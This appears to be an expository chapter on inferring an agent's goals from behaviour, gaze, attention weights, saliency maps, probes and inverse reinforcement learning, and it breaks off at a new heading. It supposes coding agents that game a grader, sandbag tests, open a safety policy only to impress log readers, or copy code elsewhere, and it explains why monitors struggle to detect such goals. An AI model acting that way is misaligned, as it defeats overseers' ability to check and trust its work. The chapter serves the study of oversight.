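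High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier has detected anything about the person. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) examined a classifier that seemed to tell from programmers' eye movements whether they had understood some code. It scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the experiment used two programs with different layouts, and participants gave most of their wrong answers after reading one of them. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers among people who had read the same program, destroying any link with understanding, the classifier still averaged 0.71 because it was detecting which program was on the screen.

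Berzak's group avoided this problem by having equal numbers of people read each paragraph with and without a question. Someone studying a coding agent's file choices would need a similar control. If honest agents worked in one folder and cheating agents in another, a classifier could separate them by learning which folder each group used.

### Looking at other people's money

Researchers have also studied whether gaze reveals selfish or generous aims. They usually measure these aims by *social value orientation*, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes, estimated from how the person chooses to divide money. Two eye-tracking experiments in *Social value orientation and information search in social dilemmas* (2013) found that people with different orientations consistently looked up different information. *The cognitive processes involved in decisions in social dilemmas* (Max Planck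 Institute for Research on Collective Goods, 2014) summarises the pattern: the further people were from pure selfishness, the more they looked at others' payoffs and the longer they took to decide.

A competitive person has as much reason as a generous one to check someone else's payoff, so looking at it doesn't show what the person wants it to be. Maeda and Hashimoto, in *Decision Processes in Prosocial vs. Proself Individuals*, tracked the eyes of 82 people with a prosocial orientation and 41 with a selfish one. Both groups looked at their partners' payoffs, the prosocial group for longer, but both looked mostly at their own. This difference is between group averages, so it doesn't show how often an observer could correctly infer one person's orientation from their gaze. Guessing "prosocial" every time, without any gaze data, would be right for two thirds of these participants.

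The goal in these studies is also less certain than in the box-shaking experiments, because the researchers inferred it from people's choices instead of assigning it. Maeda and Hashimoto inferred it from the same choices during which they tracked people's eyes. *Eye tracking social preferences* (2016) found that the motive suggested by people's eye movements broadly matched the one suggested by their choices. That agreement is reassuring, but the two kinds of evidence aren't independent, because looking can influence a choice as well as reflect a preference. In *The Power of Attention*, researchers made people more likely to choose a particular option by choosing when to interrupt the decision.

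People may also look at different things when someone is watching. Wang and Camerer ran experiments in which participants had to click to see each payoff, while a person who would receive some of the money could watch. A participant who wanted to seem fair could open the other person's payoff and then ignore it. Similarly, an AI agent could open a safety policy to impress whoever reads its log.

### What the successful observers had to go on

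Observers who inferred goals accurately usually had few to choose from. Berzak's group could distinguish two broad kinds of reading with 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 49% when choosing among three specific questions, and reconstructing the question without a list of options worked poorly on new texts. Anyone studying an AI agent can also write a short list of possible goals, but the list may omit the agent's actual goal, as it may when using Bayes' rule.

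The experiments also made the candidate goals about equally common, which is unlikely to be true of the goals an auditor worries about. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time about both honest and cheating agents, and one agent in a hundred cheats. Only about 8% of the agents it flags will be cheating.

The programs also learned from recordings labelled with the true goal, and the study of reading goals used more than 19,000 of them. An AI developer can produce labelled logs more easily than a psychologist can, by instructing an agent to pursue one goal in some runs and another in others. But an agent might investigate differently when it pursues a goal it picked up by accident in training. Logs labelled with a goal acquired in training exist only where researchers trained the goal in on purpose, as in the toxicity experiments with language models.

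Untrained human observers had no labelled recordings, but they had hands like the players' and had probably shaken a box themselves. People also form expectations early in life about how others look for information. *Intuiting Informavores* (Varga, 2024) reports that 14-month-old infants looked longer, a common sign of surprise, when someone who already knew where an object was went to check anyway. Infants also looked longer when someone chose the less informative of two equally effortful actions.

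An observer can't rely on these expectations in the same way with an AI agent. A language model has learned from human writing how people investigate things, so some of its habits may be familiar, but it lacks the human body that makes a detour tiring or a long document slow to read. Most adults can estimate how much effort an explorer needs to fetch a map, but to interpret a file an agent opened, an observer has to find out what resources the agent used to open it, such as time or some of the limited amount of text it can take in. If it used almost none, the agent may have opened the file without needing anything in it.

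## Do attention weights and saliency maps show what a neural network is pursuing?

A log shows which files a coding agent opened, but not whether it used anything in them. An observer with access to the network itself can also examine the calculation that led from the text to the next action. Two popular ways to do this are to read off the network's attention weights and to draw a *saliency map*, a picture of which parts of an input most affect the output. Both produce heat maps, but the bright spots may not show what the network is pursuing.

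### How a transformer computes attention

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, give the standard formula, which for a single query q comes to

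weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d).

Here q · k means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, d is the length of each list, and the sum runs over all the tokens i that the network can use. This step, called *softmax*, makes every weight positive and the weights add up to one. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

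Suppose the network is processing the last word of "The tests failed", with d = 4 and a query of (1, 1, 1, 1). Values are also lists, but this example uses a single number for each to keep it short.

| | The | tests | failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Query · key | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Divided by √4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
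| Value | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight × value | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The output is 1.14. "The" receives two thirds of the weight but contributes only 6% of the output because its value is so small. A heat map of the weights would still show "The" as the brightest word.

Llama-3.2-1B, one of the small models that Dangal and Shakya studied, has 16 layers with 32 attention heads in each, so it computes 512 sets of attention weights for every token. After the first layer, the numbers stored at "tests" also contain information from the words before it, so a large weight on that position in a later layer may have little to do with the word "tests".

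### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about these weights concerned a simpler network, which reads a text word by word and has a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such networks to classify film reviews, news articles and medical records, among other tasks. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

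Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with another measure of each word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one scathing film review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". With weights that stressed "was" instead, it still classified the review as negative with the same confidence.

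The case against using attention weights as explanations is strong for anyone who wants to explain a particular decision. If a heat map that highlights "was" fits the prediction as well as one that highlights "waste", the prediction gives no reason to believe either. There were exceptions, though. When a network predicted from a medical record that the patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because it depended on only a few words.

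Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had edited the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained network learns to compute these weights along with its other parameters, and nobody had shown that any network would produce the edited ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They found that on two of the news tasks, networks forced to weight all words equally did almost as well as those with ordinary attention, so scrambling the attention weights on those tasks proved nothing.

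Their best evidence that the weights are meaningful is that the original weights helped a much simpler network, which processed each word without using its neighbours. Arbitrary weights should not have helped. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
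|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The last row comes from networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original network's predictions while attending to different words. Except on anaemia, these networks' weights helped much less than the original ones.

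But those networks did exist, and they predicted about as accurately as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone looking for the one true account of how a network reached its answer. They also found the weak agreement with other measures convincing, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Trained weights carry information about which words are useful for a task, but they do not establish why the network gave a particular answer. Someone inferring an objective usually needs to know why, because the two heat maps might suggest different objectives.

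The argument continued with transformers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defended attention by isolating the part of the weights that affects the output, and found that this part had a causal role in predictions. Later experiments gave less support to raw weights. Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. The largest bonus raised the weight on these tokens by 16–24%, but it had no effect on the predictions of two models, seemed to harm a third, and had mixed effects on the fourth that roughly cancelled out. But inserting commas between clauses helped. They concluded that such tokens matter because of what the model computes at those positions, not because of how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited because they confirmed the extra weight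 only for tokens five positions back and tested some of the models in only two runs.

Other recent work evaluates a heat map by removing what it highlights. *ICE* (2026) tested maps from seven language models against a chance level of 50%. In one version of the test, maps made from GPT-2's attention weights scored between 44% and 71%, depending on the texts. When the test deleted words, 18 of 56 combinations of model, texts and method scored below chance. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest importance to a function word at the start of the sentence. In three of the models, a map's score was unrelated to how closely it matched human annotations.

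Models that reason in writing before they answer pose a further problem, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through each step of the reasoning. On two sets of questions, its method outperformed five existing methods in all 40 comparisons. These comparisons measure which inputs affected the output, which isn't enough to identify the model's objective.

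### Attention sinks

The clearest case of attention weights that don't show what a network is pursuing is the *attention sink*, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that beyond the first two layers, the language model Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the very first token, whatever it is. They attribute this to softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. The first tokens can serve this purpose because every later token can attend to them.

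To check that position mattered rather than meaning, they measured how well the larger Llama-2-13B predicted the text of a book when the model kept only part of what came before. They used perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better.

| What the model kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first four tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

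The model could barely predict text without its first four tokens, but when line breaks replaced them, it did almost as well as with the original words. So a collapse in behaviour after a token is deleted doesn't show that the model was using the token's meaning. To test that, an experimenter also has to replace the token with something else.

Later research suggests that sinks may serve a purpose. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too thoroughly. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sink tokens, like "The" in the example above, have unusually small values, so a head can put its weight there and add almost nothing. Sinks also occur beyond the start of a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker ones that appear in the middle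 layers of models from 11 families, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that strong delimiters and other tokens with little meaning can also be sinks.

Suppose a coding agent's instructions begin with a rule against editing the grading script, and a heat map shows heavy weight on the opening words. This could be a sign that the agent is minding the rule, but the same map might well appear if the instructions began with unrelated text, such as a recipe. An auditor could test whether the weight depends on position by putting other text before the rule and checking whether the weight stays with the rule or moves to the new opening.

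### How a saliency map is made

Saliency maps require only an input and an output, so they can be made for networks without an attention layer. The gradient method computes ∂f/∂xᵢ, how fast the output f changes when one part of the input, such as the brightness of pixel i, changes slightly. The perturbation method makes a larger change, such as covering or blurring a patch of the picture, and measures how much the output changes.

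Either method can miss the cause of an action. Suppose a driving agent brakes if it sees either of two red lights, and both are on. Dimming one slightly makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. Covering one makes no difference either, because the other is enough. Neither map highlights either light, even though the agent is braking because of them. Only covering both lights together would reveal this.

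Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used perturbation to study networks that had learned to play video games by reinforcement. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and calculated

saliency = ½ × ‖scores with the original screen − scores with the blurred screen‖²,

where the scores are the numbers from which the network computes the probability of each action. They made a second map the same way for the network's estimate of its future reward.

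Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that learned to win over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. As the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted little except its own paddle, with hardly any saliency on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise routine to exploit an opponent that always behaved the same way. From watching it play, they had previously thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

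They also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained some agents to imitate an expert player on screens where a few extra pixels encoded the expert's most likely move, and others on screens where those pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed that the first kind relied on the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, 35% thought the agent without hints had the more robust strategy, compared with 58% when the videos included saliency maps.

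### When the scene changes

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game. The saliency map for their Breakout agent showed a bright patch around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular explanation that such agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel and score from behind the bricks. If that were right, the patch should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted it sideways. Instead, the patch faded when they moved the tunnel left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

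The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. In the second test, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to track its place in a memorised route. When the researchers froze the score, randomised it or made it count down, the agent earned less, to varying degrees, but the saliency barely changed. The score did affect how the agent played, but its saliency gave almost no indication of how much changing it would hurt the agent's performance. In the third test, enemies had looked more salient to the researchers when they were near the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on saliency.

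These results come from one agent in each of two games. The Breakout test also tracked only the bright patch, not where the agent sent the ball, so it undermines the map as evidence for the tunnel story but doesn't quite refute the story itself. Even so, three plausible readings of the maps were not supported when tested, and the original researchers could not have known this from the maps.

One problem is that the agent never sees a blurred patch in the game, so its reaction to one may reveal little about how it handles real screens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that accounts for this. An importance score is faithful if it predicts, within a stated margin, what happens when someone alters the input, and if training has prepared the network for inputs altered in that way. By this standard, one could trust a map made by hiding words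 only if the model had seen texts with hidden words during training.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency more systematically, to measure how agents change during training, and describes earlier work in which the saliency of game-playing agents grew more like human gaze as they improved. But even a perfectly faithful map can only support a claim such as "blurring this patch would have changed this action by this much", not "the agent wants this". Greydanus and colleagues' formula squares the change in the scores, so an alien that the agent is hunting and a bomb it is dodging can be equally bright. The Pong agent's map showed mostly its own paddle, though the agent was rewarded in training for winning points, which are not an object on the screen.

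Saliency maps can still suggest what to investigate. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from a map that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was ignoring the ghosts that kill the player. This led them to check the reward, which explained the behavior, since the agent received no penalty for being caught.

### Looking for the goal inside a language model

Another approach is to search the network's internal state for the goal. Arghal and colleagues, whose agent kept fetching a useless key, did this with the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. They used square grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 and six wall densities, from an empty room to a maze. For each combination, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They gave the model the whole grid as text, with the goal marked G, and told it to get there in as few steps as possible.

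The agent behaved much as one would expect if it were trying to reach the goal with limited skill. In one set of runs, the share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 67% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no reliable difference. But the agent again favored keys, picking up a useless one in 67% of runs when it lay on one of two equally short routes.

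To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained *probes*, small networks that read information from a larger network's internal numbers. Each probe received the numbers from a middle layer just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. It was right for about 70% of squares. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the numbers, never got above about 39%, so the model seems to store the layout in a form that weighted sums can't fully recover.

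The recovered maps were blurry. The probe labelled the true goal square correctly on 83–99% of grids, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. On the largest grids, only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct. When the researchers took only the most likely square, it was the goal on 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest. The average error stayed below two squares.

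They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out a route by building on its own earlier predictions. The table compares the model's state before and after it reasoned about a move.

| What the researchers recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of all squares | 75% | 60% |
| Agent's square | 85% | 55% |
| Goal square | 83% | 56% |
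| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

After the model reasoned, the layout was harder to recover and the next move was easier to recover. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing an action. The figures fit that explanation, but by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning, so the move should be easier to recover anyway. Longer plans were easier to recover before reasoning. The decoder got the next five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for picking directions at random. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because sensible routes often continue in the same direction.

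Arghal and colleagues used the maps to check whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from lack of a goal.

The reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest. Together with the other figures, this implies that moves that were right only on the real grid outnumbered those that were right only on the decoded map by about six to one on the smallest grids, while the two were about equal on the largest. The model evidently used information about the grid that the probe had missed, so some of the apparent false beliefs may be the probe's errors. Allowing for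 several possible positions of the agent and the goal explained more of the moves, but adding positions also makes almost any move more likely to count as correct.

Finding the goal's location inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses that location to choose its actions. The prompt contained both the G and the walls, and the probe could find both. A model might record where everything is but use only some of that information. To test whether the model uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change it inside the model and see whether the action changes.

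Arghal and colleagues tried this with *activation patching*, which copies internal numbers from one run into another. They paired runs on 7×7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so the best move differed. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but patching every layer at once always changed it. In 144 control cases where both runs had the same best move, patching did not change the chosen move, so the procedure was not simply breaking the model.

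Replacing every layer's numbers for the text of the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so success with all the layers adds little to the behavioural tests, which had already shown that the model responds to a different grid. The model may still use the goal even though replacing a single layer's numbers failed, since the information may be spread over several layers. Stronger evidence would come from changing only the model's internal record of where the goal is, leaving the text alone, and seeing the agent walk to the new square.

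Even that would show only that the agent, when told to go to the goal, heads for whatever square it takes to be the goal. The agent could also see the whole grid, so it never had to search. When the researchers instead hid most of the squares until the agent came near them, it backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model. An observer who treated each of those detours as a deliberate search would have misjudged what the agent was looking for.

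## Why can different goals produce the same choices?

With enough observations of an agent, stray clicks and unlucky samples stop mattering, but an observer still can't be sure of the agent's objective because more than one would fit everything it did. An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable from behaviour in one environment, and records of attention have their own ambiguities.

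### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

A reward that is the same in every state, such as zero, fits any behaviour, because the agent's actions cannot change the total. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged. These two changes hardly matter for goal inference, because the agent still ranks outcomes in the same order.

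*Potential shaping* is less obvious and can matter more. The analyst picks any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent enters its second state, s₁, it gains γΦ(s₁). When it leaves one step later, it loses Φ(s₁), which the discount reduces to γΦ(s₁). The two cancel, and the same happens at every later state. Only the potential of the starting state, s₀, is left over:

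total change = −Φ(s₀).

This is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy that was best before is still best.

Suppose a coding agent can submit a guess immediately, or read the specification and then submit a proper repair. The discount factor is 0.9. The potential is 10 after the agent has read the specification and before it submits, and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
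|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Submit a repair after reading | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Submit a guess without reading | 4 | 4 |

Reading first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped one. Guessing is worth 4 under both, so the agent reads first either way. But under the original reward it reads in order to make the repair, while under the shaped one it likes reading specifications and gets nothing from the repair that follows.

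The agent's mistakes don't help distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the noisy-rationality formula depends only on the differences between those Q-values, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Straub and colleagues could distinguish an agent that needed the light from one that liked it partly because they had fixed the form of the costs in advance, which ruled out most of these alternative rewards.

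Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. Their agent values some randomness in its choices as well as reward, which leads to a formula much like the one for noisy rationality, with λ in place of 1/β. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the agent's policy and of how the environment works. They then prove that for any list of numbers v(s), one per state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the agent's expected total from each state:

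R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′).

Any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term, averaged over the states that might come next.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the action probabilities must add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, which is more than a million for the coding agent with twenty files.

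If v(s) is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is λ log π(a | s), so the agent appears to like each action more the more often it takes it. On this account, it opens the specification because it likes doing so. This explanation fits the agent's choices perfectly but reveals nothing about its aims. Cao and colleagues point out that the problem arises because an action may bring reward now or later, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two. They prove that observing the agent in a second environment, if it differs enough from the first, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

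### Opposed goals, identical attention

Agents with different goals can choose to look at the same information, even when their actions would often differ. Suppose two states are equally likely, and one agent earns 10 if its guess matches the true state. Its opponent earns 10 if its own guess doesn't match. As in the earlier guessing game, a perfect look is worth half of what is at stake, so both agents will buy it at any price below 5.

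They would also agree about any other look, however inaccurate, because one agent's best guess is always the opposite of the other's. An observer who saw only what they looked at could never tell them apart. For example, a security engineer and a burglar might both check whether a window is locked. The observer learns that the lock matters to both, but not which of them wants it open. What they do next, such as locking the window or climbing through it, would usually show which one does.

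Sometimes even the agent's next action doesn't reveal its goal. Suppose the first agent also gains 100 whenever the first state holds, whatever it guesses. This adds 50 to its expected gain whether or not it looks, so it looks in the same cases and makes the same guesses as before. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices which state it hopes to find, unless it can act to bring that state about.

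The same information can be useful for different goals, whether or not they are opposed. An agent that wants to fix a bug, one that wants to pass the grader by any means and one that wants to copy the code elsewhere will probably all begin by listing the files. If all three are equally likely to do this, then by Bayes' rule, observing it doesn't change the probability of any of the goals. Opening the grading script was informative in the first example only because an agent with one goal was much more likely to do it than an agent with the other. Agents often begin with the files that nearly every goal requires, so the start of a log may be the least informative part.

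### When the observer is wrong about how the agent chooses

An observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an account of how the agent turns its goal into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common models: the agent is always optimal, it is noisily rational, or it values randomness as in Cao and colleagues' model. For each, they work out which rewards no data could tell apart. They also derive the exact conditions under which the inferred reward stays correct even though the agent departs from the model.

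Skalse and Abate argue that no simple model will be entirely right about people, so it matters whether a nearly correct model yields a nearly correct reward. The earlier work they review gives mixed results. One experiment found that wrong models of human choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Another found that being wrong about which options the agent could choose from is sometimes catastrophic. An observer could make this mistake by assuming that a search agent considered every paper in a database.

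*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume she is noisily rational, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who instead assumes that she gives in to short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

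Okcu and colleagues point out that a language model may make a bad move because it has a wrong belief, has an unwanted preference, or fails to act on either. When their model had to move without reasoning first, the values they inferred predicted only 29% of its moves in new situations, barely better than guessing. The same method recovered much more structure from the moves of an optimal planner, which suggests that the language model's choices didn't fit the method's assumptions well.

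### Goals and irrationality

An observer whose behavioural model might be wrong could try to learn both the model and the agent's goal from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.

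Suppose a coding agent reads the specification and then fixes the bug. Each of these pairs explains everything it does:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| It works competently towards its goal | The bug fixed |
| It follows a fixed routine, whatever its goal | Nothing |
| It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the actions it takes |
| It works competently against its goal | The bug left in place |

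Any reward is compatible with the agent's behaviour, because its planner might ignore the reward and follow a fixed routine. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since the routine can specify what to do in every one. This is a serious problem for an assistant trying to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from earlier work to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward compatible with the behaviour.

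The natural response is that only the first row is a sensible explanation, and that simplicity should favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
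2. The fixed routine is just that description plus a line or two, which makes it one of the simplest explanations.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the correct pair takes only two minus signs, so an agent that fails at the opposite goal is about as simple as one that succeeds at its own.
4. The correct pair also has to specify where the agent falls short of its goal and by how much, which takes extra information.

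The first three steps are proofs that assume a reasonable programming language. The fourth is a conjecture supported by examples. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and an account of human irrationality would have to include this difference. People also disagree about which choices are rational, both across and within cultures.

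The fourth step is disputable. If a few aims and habits generate someone's behaviour, the correct pair might be the shortest description of it. But the first three steps would still hold, and the correct pair would be shorter than its mirror image by at most two minus signs. Simplicity alone is therefore a poor reason to believe that an agent wants what it achieves.

Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others want and how sensibly they act. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), for example, people wrote explanations for a simulated agent's choices, and their top three kinds of explanation were also the three that a Bayesian model rated highest. Explanations that mentioned preferences or false beliefs did better than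 ones that mentioned inconsistency over time. This shows that people's assumptions can be written down, but not that they are correct for a language model.

### How far an assumption of competence helps

Shah and colleagues tested how much an observer has to assume. They simulated twelve agents in small mazes with seven rewarded squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were impatient, short-sighted, or wrong about how reliably their moves would work. Half of the twelve also chose partly at random. The researchers then used a neural network to infer the rewards from the agents' policies in 8,000 mazes. To score an inferred reward, they planned a route with it and calculated what fraction of the maximum true reward the route would earn.

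| What the method assumed about the agent | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its competence | 2.6% |
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| It is close to optimal, and the data show how it differs | 86.4% |
| It plans as it did in 7,000 mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |

With no assumption about competence, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. In the fourth row, the method started from a perfect planner and then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the behaviour. This modest assumption was enough to recover most of the value. So Armstrong and Mindermann are right that an observer has to assume something, but it may not have to assume much.

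The method that assumed nothing still predicted the agents' moves better. In new mazes, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the method that started from competence. Yet the rewards inferred by the method that assumed nothing earned the same 2.6% for all twelve agents, as we would expect if the network had learned to predict behaviour without using the reward. Judging goals by prediction, as Dennett does, can therefore mislead, because an account of an agent can predict well even when the goal in it is useless.

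The evidence is limited because the agents were simulated and mostly competent, so the assumption of competence was usually true. Shah and colleagues also assumed that each agent planned in the same way in every maze. Their network only approximated planning, which made it considerably less accurate. For the perfect planner, the network recovered about 86% of the reward, while an exact calculation recovered 98%. The assumption of competence is also wrong for an agent that deliberately does badly on a test, because an observer who relied on it would conclude that the agent wanted a low score for its own sake.

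### Predicting the agent somewhere new

An observer who knows what a competent agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its choices there also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an observer can still narrow down the agent's behaviour there. They assume the agent maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

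One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of every 100 patients it learned from, 40 had healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps all 40 of them, and treatment 0 helps 20. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

The AI knows what happens to the 40 patients who had healthy blood pressure anyway. For the other 60, it has never seen either treatment combined with healthy blood pressure, so it might believe that each treatment helps any number of them, from none to all. It could therefore expect treatment 1 to help between 40 and 100 patients, and treatment 0 between 20 and 80. At one extreme, treatment 0 helps 40 more patients than treatment 1, and at the other, treatment 1 helps 80 more than treatment 0. The observer can't rule out either choice, even though they know the AI's goal and the AI's record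 is perfect.

The limits are tighter when the new situation resembles the old one. If 90 of the 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and treatment 1 had helped all 90 of them while treatment 0 had helped 45, then treatment 1 would help at least 90 patients in the new setting and treatment 0 at most 55. The observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these limits, which become tighter when the agent has learned in several environments.

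They also prove that if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Uncertainty about the goal also widens the limits. Suppose the AI is pursuing a private notion of health, and when the official measure says a patient is healthy, the private notion agrees at least 90% of the time. In the original example, treatment 0 could then be ahead by as many as 64 patients by the AI's own standard, instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the private notion relates to the official one, the AI's behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

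Correctly inferring an agent's goal from its logs isn't enough to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. An honest coding agent might delete a file that it wrongly believes is a duplicate, and there might be no sign of that belief in the logs of its earlier work.

### Easy motives and hard values

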